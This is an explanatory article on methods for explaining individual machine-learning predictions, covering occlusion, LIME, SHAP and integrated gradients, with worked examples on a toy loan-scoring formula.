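# Explainers for individual AI predictions

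## What is an explainer?

An explainer is a procedure that takes a trained machine learning model and one of its predictions and returns an explanation of why the model made that prediction. A bank might use one after its credit-scoring model rejects an applicant, or a hospital after a model flags something on a scan. The explanation can be a set of scores for how much each piece of information counted, a rule, a changed version of the case that gets a different prediction, an example from the model's training data, or a few sentences of text. The field that develops these tools is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

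Many automated systems work without an explainer. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that aircraft collision-avoidance software has run for years without explaining its decisions, because engineers understand the problem well and can describe it precisely. But people who are refused a loan want to know why, though hardly anyone asks for reasons when a loan is approved. Sometimes the reasons for a decision turn out to be bad. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, describe a program that St. George's, a London medical school, used to screen applicants in the 1970s and 1980s. The program made no reference to ethnicity, but it still marked down women and ethnic minorities, using information inferred from surnames and places of birth.

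### Models, features and predictions

A machine learning model is a function. It takes in a description of a case and puts out a prediction, which may be a category (approve or decline) or a number (a score), and which need not concern the future. The description consists of features: measurable properties such as income, age or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Nobody writes the details of the function by hand. A learning algorithm works through a set of training examples with known answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make the average error as small as it can. In symbols, it looks for the model *h* that minimises

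(1/*n*) Σ *S*(*h*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ stands for the features of the *i*-th of *n* examples, *y*ᵢ for its known answer, and *S* for a measure of how far the prediction lies from that answer. Nothing in this expression rewards a model for being readable.

A neural network is a model with many parameters, arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Such models are often called black boxes because, although anyone could check each arithmetic step, a large network performs billions of them for one prediction, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself.

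### The loan example

It helps to have a model small enough to see through, so that one can check what an explainer returns against what the model really does. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with this formula, and approves at 50 points or more:

score = 50 + income − debt − (late-payment flag × debt)

Income and debt are in thousands. The flag is 1 if the applicant has made late payments and 0 otherwise, so the formula subtracts the debt twice for late payers.

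| | Income | Debt | Late-payment flag | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 30 | 20 | 1 | 40 | Declined |
| Reference applicant | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80 | Approved |

The applicant's score is 50 + 30 − 20 − 20 = 40, and the reference applicant's is 50 + 40 − 10 − 0 = 80. An explainer that compares the two has to account for the 40-point gap. Income accounts for 10 points whatever the other features are, because the applicant earns 10 thousand less and the formula simply adds income. Debt and the flag together account for the other 30. Because the formula multiplies those two, there is no single obvious way to divide the 30 points between them, and explainers can divide them differently even if they all compute correctly.

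### Definitions, and where they differ

An explainer can be written as a function that takes a model, an input and often some reference data, and returns an explanation that a person can read. In the loan example, the model is the formula, the input is the applicant's three features, and the reference data is the second applicant. Most surveys of the field define something similar, usually called an "explanator", but they differ on what else the definition should include.

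Burkart and Huber define an explanator as a function that maps a learned model and some data to one member of the set of all possible explanations. For a single prediction, the data is the input and the model's answer to it. In their account, an explanator makes no predictions itself and always relies on a model. They also hold that even a readable model needs an explanator, because something has to extract the relevant weights or rules and present them to a person.

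Guidotti and colleagues' formal definition also requires a surrogate, a simpler predictor that imitates the black box near the case in question. One function takes the black box and a dataset and returns the surrogate. The explanator then takes the black box, the surrogate and the case, and returns the explanation. This suits explainers that fit a surrogate, but it is a poor match for those that compute an explanation directly from a neural network, and Burkart and Huber treat surrogates as only one of two routes to explaining a single prediction. Guidotti and colleagues also describe an explanation as an "interface" between people and a decision maker that is, among other things, "an accurate proxy of the decision maker". Taken strictly, this rules out inaccurate explanations, yet much of the research on explainers consists of finding them. It seems better to count whatever an explainer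 returns as an explanation, and then to test its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it represents what the model did.

The loosest definition comes from Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), who reviewed more than 50 earlier surveys for *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They define an explanator as an implemented function that outputs explanations. It usually needs the model, often needs valid data samples, and occasionally needs user feedback. The recipient can be another piece of software. That is coherent, but explaining is much easier when no person has to understand the output.

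The international standards bodies ISO and IEC note "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field in their technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025). They define explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for the system's behaviour. By this definition, a system can be explainable without a separate explainer, and adding one does not help if the audience cannot understand its output. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, similarly define explainability as insights that lead to understanding. Their example is the decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A drawing of a small tree explains a prediction to anyone who knows how to read it, but as the tree grows, the drawing stops helping, even though it still shows every branch.

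Related terms are also used inconsistently. *Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on the subject, uses "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably and reserves "explanation" for individual predictions. Burkart and Huber report a common usage in which interpretability means understanding how a model works as a whole, while explainability concerns models that people cannot understand directly. Readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one follows.

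### Why this rather than that

People's why-questions, such as "why did the model decline me?", are contrastive, meaning that they ask why one thing happened rather than another. This is the most influential finding of *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), which drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the thing that did not the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken, yet the right answer depends on it. If Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

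A contrast also makes an explanation shorter. One of Miller's examples is a program that sorts pictures of arthropods. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" only has to mention the six legs, not the eyes, wings or stingers. Without a foil, a full explanation of "beetle" would have to list all of these features.

Miller sets out a scheme from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that distinguishes contrasts within one object, between two objects, and in one object over time. The loan applicant could ask about all three. "Why was I refused rather than approved?" concerns the 10 points between the applicant's score of 40 and the threshold of 50. "Why did I score 40 when the other applicant scored 80?" concerns the 40-point gap between the two applicants. "Why was I refused this year when the bank approved me last year?" concerns whatever has changed since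 then. Someone who asks only "Why was I declined?" could mean any of these.

Van Bouwel and Weber reject the claim that every why-question has an implicit foil. They think some people just want to know how a fact came about, with no gaps in the causal chain. Either way, an explainer needs a comparison. To say that a low income lowered the applicant's score by 10 points, it has to measure from some other income. The reference input, often called the baseline, is the case or set of cases it measures from, and changing it changes the explanation. For example, someone who also has a debt of 20 and a record of late payments but earns 40 scores exactly 50 and gets the loan. With this person as the baseline, the gap is now 10 points, and income accounts for all of it. Debt and the late-payment flag account for none of it, although neither the model nor the declined applicant has changed.

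Miller also argues that extracting the causes of a decision and displaying them, as many explainers do, is causal attribution, and that a person may or may not be able to make an explanation out of it. Unlike a table of forty feature scores, a person explaining something to someone else picks one or two causes and fits them to what the listener already knows.

### Inputs, processing and outputs

One can sort explainers by the part of the model's work that they analyse, and this also settles how much access each one needs.

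Some explainers change the input features and observe how the prediction changes. If setting the applicant's flag to 0 raises the score from 40 to 60, the flag mattered. LIME and SHAP, probably the two best-known explainers, both work this way. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they are model-agnostic, meaning the same code can explain a neural network, a decision tree or the loan formula. However, they have to run the model, often many times. Guidotti and colleagues note that the literature mostly passes over two practical questions: whether the user can query the model at will or has only a fixed list of past decisions, and whether the user knows all the features the model uses. A developer can generally query the model at will and knows its features, but a declined applicant usually has neither advantage.

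Other explainers use the model's internal processing. They read a neural network's activations or compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one number inside the model or at its input changes slightly. These explainers are model-specific because they need access to the model's parameters and often a particular kind of architecture. Schwalbe and Finzel describe a mixed case, DeepRED, which extracts decision trees that link the outputs of each layer of a network to those of the next. It needs the layer outputs but not the full design of the network.

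The remaining source is the output itself, when the model can produce language. A language model, a neural network that generates text, can answer a question and then, if asked, write out why it gave that answer, which is called a self-explanation. Getting one takes no more access than an ordinary conversation, but it only works with models that can write, which rules out the loan formula. Developers have also deliberately built systems that explain their outputs. Schwalbe and Finzel cite a 2016 image classifier that Hendricks and colleagues trained alongside a text generator, which wrote out reasons for each classification. In both cases a trained network generates the reasons, and they may or may not match what happened inside it.

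The term "black box" covers two different obstacles to understanding a system, which the draft specification that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025 names separately. In a closed box, a program can obtain only the system's outputs. In an opaque box, people could not follow the system's workings even if they saw them. The loan formula behind a bank's website is closed but not opaque, so people could understand it if the bank published it. A neural network can remain opaque even when anyone can download it. An explainer that reads activations can help with opacity, but it does not work on a closed system.

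A local explanation concerns one prediction, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. "Each thousand of debt lowers the score by one point, or by two for late payers" is a global statement about the loan formula. "Your debt of 20 took 40 points off your score" is a local statement, and it is wrong for the reference applicant. Explainers of individual predictions are local by definition, though their output is easy to misread as global.

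The other distinction is whether explanation comes after training or is part of the model's design. A post hoc explainer explains a model that was trained without regard to being explained. A model is interpretable by design if its developers built it so that people can follow the parts that produce its predictions. Post hoc explainers can also be used on interpretable models, and the loan example does this so that the explainer's answer can be checked.

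### Explaining and justifying

Explaining why a model made a prediction is different from justifying a decision, which means showing why it is right. Suppose the bank's records wrongly show that the applicant has paid late. "The formula subtracted your debt a second time because the flag was 1" is then a correct explanation of the score of 40, but the decision is still a mistake, because with the right flag the score is 60 and the loan is approved. Conversely, a loan officer might defend the refusal by pointing out that people with heavy debts often default. That argument may be sound, but it doesn't explain what the formula did.

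Biran and McKeown distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system arrives at its prediction, from a justification, which gives reasons to believe the prediction and need not match how the system works. Sokol and Flach trace this distinction in the field to them. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) presents a tool that writes justifications for people with no training in machine learning. In an experiment, the tool significantly helped people decide correctly whether predictions were accurate.

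The ISO/IEC draft makes the same distinction. A rationale is the information on which the system actually based its decision, and a justification is information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. But the draft defines an explanation as either one, expressed in a way that humans can understand. A bank could therefore issue a text that meets this definition but contains nothing about its model. Miller, who keeps the terms separate, observes that if the aim of an explanation is to win people's trust, a convincing account might serve better than the true one. For this reason, researchers distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person, from its faithfulness.

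### From expert systems to LIME and SHAP

People wanted programs to explain themselves long before the current tools existed. Schwalbe and Finzel go back to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would store their knowledge as statements in a formal language, which people could read and correct. *Asking Why in AI* dates research on explainability to the 1970s, the period of the first expert systems, which drew conclusions from rules that specialists had helped to write. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, accepted two questions about its reasoning. A doctor who typed WHY when the program asked for a test result saw the rule it was trying to apply, and HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. This worked because MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying those rules, so displaying them provided most of an explanation. Expert systems lost popularity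 in the 1990s, and neural networks, which contain no such rules, needed other methods of explanation. In 1992 Craven and Shavlik presented ways of visualising what a network computes, and in 1995 they published TREPAN, which extracts a decision tree that approximates a trained model. The abbreviation XAI appeared in 2004. Most of the methods that people still call explainers appeared between 2015 and 2017. Layer-wise relevance propagation (2015) and Grad-CAM (2017) trace a prediction back through a network's layers, while LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) vary a model's inputs and observe how the prediction changes, without examining the model's internals.

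## How does changing the input show what a prediction depends on?

If a prediction depends on a feature, changing that feature should change the prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) covers 26 published methods that work on this principle, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Each method simulates removing features from the input and measures the effect, much as John Stuart Mill's method of difference compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

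Most models cannot make a prediction if a feature's value is missing. The loan formula cannot score an applicant whose income is blank, so an explainer has to substitute another income, such as the reference applicant's.

### Occlusion

Occlusion resets one feature at a time to its reference value and records how far the prediction moves. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods, credit it to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a patch across an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed at each position. Feature *i* gets the value

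φᵢ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* reset)

where *f* is the model and *x* the case to explain. For the declined applicant, measured against the reference applicant, this gives:

| Reset | Score after the reset | Occlusion value |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Debt from 20 to 10 | 60 | −20 |
| Late-payment flag from 1 to 0 | 60 | −20 |

The values sum to −50, although the applicant is only 40 points behind. The extra 10 points come from the product of debt and flag in the formula. Raising the debt from 10 to 20 lowers the score by 10 points for someone who pays on time, and adding the flag lowers it by 10 points for someone with a debt of 10, but making both changes lowers it by 30. The additional 10-point drop occurs only when both changes are present. Resetting either feature removes it, so occlusion includes it in both values. If we instead start from the reference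 applicant and switch one feature at a time to the declined applicant's value, each feature gets −10. These values sum to −30 because they leave out the additional drop.

The occlusion values are all correct as what-if statements, and any one of the three resets would be enough for approval. But the values can't be read as shares of a total. Occlusion has a bigger problem when either of two features is enough to produce the same prediction. Suppose a bank declines anyone who has a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment. If an applicant has both, resetting only one doesn't change the refusal, so occlusion gives each a value of zero.

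### LIME: a simple model fitted nearby

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, changes many features at once and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Divide the case into components that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of similar pixels in an image. The model itself may use quite different features.
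2. Create variants of the case by switching off random subsets of the components, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the model on each variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the weighted results, using at most *K* components. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

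Formally, the explanation of *x* is the surrogate *g*, out of a class of simple models, that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

with L = Σ πₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² and πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *z* is a variant, and *z*′ is the list of ones and zeros that records which components it keeps. L measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model, and πₓ gives more weight to errors on close variants. *D* is a distance, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity, and in the paper it is infinite for any surrogate with more than *K* components. Trying every set of *K* components would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select *K* of them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by least squares.

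One example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen texts. LIME's explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier relied on such words.

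For numerical data such as the loan applications, the sampler can vary the values instead of switching them off. Suppose it changes the declined applicant's income and debt slightly and holds the flag at 1, so the formula is 50 + income − 2 × debt. An applicant with an income of 31 and a debt of 20 scores 41, and one with an income of 30 and a debt of 21 scores 38. The fit recovers the exact slopes, +1 for income and −2 for debt. These are rates per thousand, so they are not directly comparable with occlusion's values. Multiplying each slope by the applicant's difference from the reference applicant gives −10 for income and −20 for debt, the same as occlusion, because both calculations keep the flag at 1.

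### How wide is the neighbourhood?

The slopes become less certain once the sampler varies the flag too, because no straight-line formula can reproduce the product of flag and debt. Suppose the sampler sets the flag to 0 in half the variants, draws debts symmetrically around 20 regardless of the flag, and counts a change of flag as a distance of 1. With enough variants, the fitted slope for debt is −(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of the total weight on variants with the flag at 1. The width σ determines that share:

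| Width σ | Weight on variants with the flag at 1 | Slope for debt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | −1.98 |
| 1 | 73% | −1.73 |
| 3 | 53% | −1.53 |

The fit in the narrow neighbourhood describes late payers, such as the applicant. The fit in the wide one describes a mixture of late payers and others, none of whom has a slope of −1.5. But a narrower neighbourhood is not always better, because it gives most variants almost no weight. The fit then depends on few variants and becomes noisier.

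Randomness has a similar effect. The slope is roughly −1.7 if 7 of 10 equally weighted variants happen to have the flag at 1, and roughly −1.4 if the next run draws only 4. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant variants count for little. But *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) reports that LIME's stability across repeated runs is poor and depends heavily on the model being explained. The paper scored each explainer's stability on a range of datasets, once for each of two classifiers. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.43 for LIME, against 0.88 for the paper's own explainer, so LIME's stability with one classifier was a weak guide to its stability with the other.

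A user can measure how consistent LIME's explanations are by running it several times on the same case. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) keeps the image, the model and the settings fixed, draws new variants for each run, and averages the rank correlation between every pair of runs. A value of 1 means all runs put the components in the same order. A few runs are usually enough, according to *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), although on one dataset five runs made the features look more clearly separated than they were. But the surrogate can be inaccurate even when the runs agree. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the case, and they suggest showing the user how well the surrogate fits. Selecting components also can't explain some behaviour. For example, no set of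 image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the model responds to the colour of the whole picture.

### Shapley values

Occlusion leaves open how to divide an effect that several features produce together. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides it using a method from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea, treating features as the participants and the prediction as the proceeds. Others had already applied Shapley values to single predictions, including Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose sampling method Lundberg and Lee discuss.

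Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the features in the set *S* are "present". With *d* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to the set. The first is the probability that, if the features arrived in random order, exactly the members of *S* would come before *i*.

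In the loan example, let "present" mean that a feature has the declined applicant's value and "absent" that it has the reference applicant's. There are eight combinations:

| Features present | Income | Debt | Flag | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Income | 30 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Debt | 40 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Late payments | 40 | 10 | 1 | 70 |
| Income and debt | 30 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
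| Income and late payments | 30 | 10 | 1 | 60 |
| Debt and late payments | 40 | 20 | 1 | 50 |
| All three | 30 | 20 | 1 | 40 |

Adding income lowers the score by 10 whatever else is present, so its Shapley value is −10. Adding debt lowers the score by 10 if the flag is absent and by 20 if it is present. With the weights from the formula, its value is

⅓ (70 − 80) + ⅙ (60 − 70) + ⅙ (50 − 70) + ⅓ (40 − 60) = −15

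The same calculation gives −15 for late payments. The three values sum to −40, the whole gap between the two applicants. Debt comes before the flag in half of all orders and after it in the other half, so each receives half of the extra 10 points.

Shapley justified the even split with a set of conditions, or axioms, that only this formula satisfies. The values have to add up to the total (efficiency). Two participants who contribute the same to every group get equal values (symmetry), and one who never contributes anything gets zero (dummy). If a game is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs (linearity). The proof of uniqueness, as Sarpong and Commey outline it, breaks a game into simple pieces. In the loan formula, the 40-point gap consists of 10 points from income alone, 10 from debt alone, 10 from the flag alone and 10 that need both debt and the flag. Income gets nothing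 from the last piece by the dummy axiom, and debt and the flag get 5 each by efficiency and symmetry. Adding up the pieces, as linearity requires, gives −10 for income, −15 for debt and −15 for the flag, which are the only values the axioms allow.

Lundberg and Lee state the conditions differently. Local accuracy requires the starting value plus the attributions to equal the prediction. Missingness requires an absent feature to get an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features. They prove that only Shapley values meet all three conditions among explanations that add up one number per feature.

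The theorem fixes how to divide the total once the function *v* is given, but it does not determine *v* or prove that an even split is what the applicant needs to know. Someone who sees late payment as the offence and debt as ordinary might well want to put the whole penalty on the late-payment flag.

### Changing the reference

If the reference applicant earns 30 instead of 40, their score falls to 70, the gap shrinks to 30 points, and the Shapley values become 0 for income and −15 each for debt and late payments. The declined applicant's income still adds 30 points to their score, but its Shapley value is zero because both applicants now earn the same.

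Changing the reference can also move points between features. If the reference applicant earns 40 and owes 10 but has a late-payment flag, they score 70, and the values are −10 for income, −20 for debt and 0 for late payments. Debt now gets all of the extra points that it previously shared. Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the model *x*₁ × *x*₂ at the input (1, 1). Each feature gets one half when the reference is (0, 0), but the second feature gets the full 1 when the reference is (1, 0). They consider this dependence on the reference correct, and see a fault only when researchers leave their reference unstated or present the result as the only possible one.

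### What does a missing feature mean?

In practice, SHAP usually compares a case with many others, which researchers call the background data. There are two main ways of using them. The marginal value function, also called interventional, keeps the present features at the applicant's values, fills in the absent ones from randomly chosen people in the background data, and averages the model's outputs:

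*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest) ]

The conditional value function averages only over people who share the applicant's values for the present features:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*X*) | *X*_S = *x*_S ]

The two agree if the features are statistically independent. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains that when features correlate, fixing one changes the likely values of the others, which shifts the attributions.

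Adding an entry to the loan example shows how the marginal and conditional functions differ. Suppose the bank also records whether it has sent an applicant a reminder letter. The formula doesn't use this entry, but everyone with a late-payment flag has had a letter and nobody else has. Suppose also that everyone in the background data earns 30 and owes 20, and that half of them have the flag. Their average score is 50, so the declined applicant is 10 points below average. With the marginal function, late payments get −10 and the letter gets 0. With the conditional function, knowing that the applicant has either the flag or the letter lowers the expected score to 40, so each gets −5, even though the formula doesn't use the letter entry.

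This is the main argument for the marginal function. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that the conditional function confuses association with causation. The opposing argument is that the marginal function runs the model on cases that do not occur, such as a person with a late-payment flag who has never had a letter. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output may be arbitrary. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional function in risk management for this reason. Covert and colleagues defend the conditional function as the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

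The marginal function seems better for showing what the model did with its inputs, since it cannot give credit to an input the model never uses. But an investigator may also want to know what a score reveals about people. For the St. George's admissions program, marginal values would have given ethnicity zero, whereas a conditional attribution could have picked up its connection with surnames and places of birth.

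Researchers have not settled on either the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional function, then assume independent features to make the calculation practical, which turns it into the marginal one. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, whereas Günther, Szabados and colleagues work with the marginal version in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026) and call it widely used. The conditional version requires an additional estimate of how the features depend on one another, since this is normally unknown. An error in that estimate carries into the explanation even if the rest of the calculation is exact.

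### The cost of exact values

Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so 3 features have 8, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about a billion. With background data, each combination takes many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. It fits a linear surrogate to the outputs for different combinations, but replaces LIME's measure of closeness with the weight

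π(*S*) = (*d* − 1) / [ C(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|) ]

where C(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full combination, which forces the surrogate to match both exactly. Very small and very large combinations count most. With ten features, a combination of one has 70 times the weight of a combination of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that the surrogate's coefficients are then the Shapley values.

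In the loan example, all six intermediate combinations have the same weight, and the regression returns −10, −15 and −15, which are the correct shares of the gap. But a surrogate with these coefficients does not reproduce the formula. It misses four of the six scores by 5 points. For example, it predicts 65 instead of 70 when only debt is present.

Running the regression on a sample of combinations reduces computation but introduces sampling error. Current estimators reduce this error with paired sampling, which runs each combination together with its opposite, the one that contains exactly the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* that this works because Shapley values depend only on the differences between opposite combinations, so the rest of the model's behaviour is noise for this purpose. With three features and no interaction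 among all three, a single pair is enough to find one feature's value. The score is 70 with debt alone and 60 with income and late payments. The difference is 10 and the total to divide is −40, so the exact value for debt is (−40 + 10) / 2 = −15.

Their estimator, OddSHAP, combines this result with a search for important interactions. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks with 14 to 101 features, and it had the best average rank with roughly 100 evaluations allowed per feature. On one task with 60 features, it used 5,521 of the more than 10¹⁸ possible combinations. These schemes mostly choose which combinations to run before any outputs are available. *ShapleyOG* (2026) instead proposes using the outputs so far to choose the next combinations.

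TreeSHAP avoids sampling combinations of features, but it only works for models made of decision trees. Each path through a tree tests only a few features, so the algorithm can track how all combinations would move down the branches without running them one by one. Its running time grows with *T* × *L* × *D*², where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves and *D* the depth. This expression does not include the number of features in the dataset, and it equals 400,000 for 500 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5. TreeSHAP offers two definitions of a missing feature, one using background data and one using the proportions of training cases that went down each branch, so two people can report different "exact" values for the same prediction.

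### Reruns that change the reasons

Sampling noise matters more for the order of the features, which is what people usually read, than for the size of each attribution. In the loan example, debt and late payments tie at −15, so even a tiny error can determine which comes first.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how often this happens with real data. They kept the trained model and the case fixed, drew 100 background cases at random, and repeated the explanation five times with a new draw each time. In one credit example, the main reasons for a refusal were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, checking account and credit history in another, although the bank's decision was the same each time.

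That was an extreme case, and the results varied widely between datasets. For a neural network on a larger credit dataset, the leading feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, it stayed the same in about 96 to 97% of runs. The numerical distances between attributions looked small throughout, so checking only those distances would have missed the problem. Even confident predictions sometimes had unstable explanations.

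More background data would help, but it takes more computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases with 100 background cases and 1,024 combinations. They also tried replacing the random background with a few cluster averages. Repeated runs then agreed much better, but the attributions often moved away from those computed with the full training data. Using cluster averages in effect changes the reference applicant, so the more consistent attributions come from a different comparison.

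They advise running SHAP several times and reporting how much the ranking varies. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, gives a way to check one part of the error with less computation. The method never draws the same combination twice and estimates a variance for each Shapley value from the sample. But it holds the value function fixed, so it cannot detect variation from the choice of background cases. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much SHAP and LIME results change when only the random seed changes, and uses that change as a baseline for judging other differences.

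### Reporting an attribution

Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods by the choices that define them. Methods that change inputs are defined mainly by the reference, the value function and the distribution of the variants. Two other choices apply to gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients: the path between the reference and the input, and the rule for passing credit backwards through a network. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that includes the model's output, the definition of the features, the reference, the value function, the number of samples and the random seeds.

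Even the first of these, the choice of output, can change the result. The Shapley values of −10, −15 and −15 explain the loan score. If the explainer uses the decision instead, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the values change. Seven of the eight combinations reach the 50 points needed for approval, and only the full one falls short. Whichever feature is added last therefore accounts for the whole change from approval to refusal, and each of the three gets −⅓. Income now counts as much as debt, although the formula, applicant and reference are the same.

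Explainers often disagree for reasons like these. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that the explainers use the same output and features, then comparing their references and value functions, and finally measuring each explainer's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks should count as a real disagreement about the model.

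## How do gradients and layer activity trace a prediction back to its input?

Explainers that only change the input may have to run a model thousands of times. An explainer with access to a neural network's parameters can instead score every input feature in one backward pass. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how strongly each number affects the result. Developers use the same calculation, called backpropagation, to train networks, but an explainer leaves the parameters unchanged and continues the calculation down to the input.

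### The gradient as a slope

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan formula, the slopes are

∂score/∂income = 1, ∂score/∂debt = −(1 + flag), ∂score/∂flag = −debt

For the declined applicant, the gradients are 1, −2 and −20. The first two match the slopes that LIME found with the flag held at 1. The −20 is harder to interpret because a late-payment flag can't change slightly. An applicant's flag is either 0 or 1, although the formula also accepts values such as 0.5.

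Multiplying each slope by the applicant's difference from the reference applicant gives the same values as occlusion, −10, −20 and −20, because the formula is linear in each feature when the others stay fixed. In a curved model, the slope at one point can poorly predict the effect of a larger change.

Gradients are least reliable when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU is a function common in neural networks that turns negative numbers into 0. The output rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient assigns *x* no importance, although *x* is the only input and raising it from 0 produced the entire output. A similar problem occurs when a predicted probability is close to 1, because it can barely rise any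 further.

### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose is to collect the slopes all the way from the reference input to the explained input. Let *x*′ be the reference and *x* the case, and move between them in a straight line, so that the current point is *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′), with α running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this path at the rate

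d*f*/dα = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ

with every slope taken at the current point. Each term of the sum belongs to one feature. Integrating that term over the path gives the feature's integrated gradient:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ (*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) dα

Each feature's value is its difference from the reference multiplied by its average slope along the path. Integrating a rate of change gives the total change, so the values add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). This property, called completeness, corresponds to the efficiency axiom for Shapley values. In the levelled-off example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, so *x* now gets credit for the whole change.

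In the loan example, the path leads from the reference applicant to the declined one:

| α | Income | Debt | Flag | Score | Slope for income | Slope for debt | Slope for flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80 | 1 | −1 | −10 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 15 | 0.5 | 62.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −15 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 40 | 1 | −2 | −20 |

Each slope is constant or changes steadily, so its average is the value in the middle row. Multiplying these averages by the differences of −10, 10 and 1 gives −10 for income, −15 for debt and −15 for late payments, which add up to the 40-point gap.

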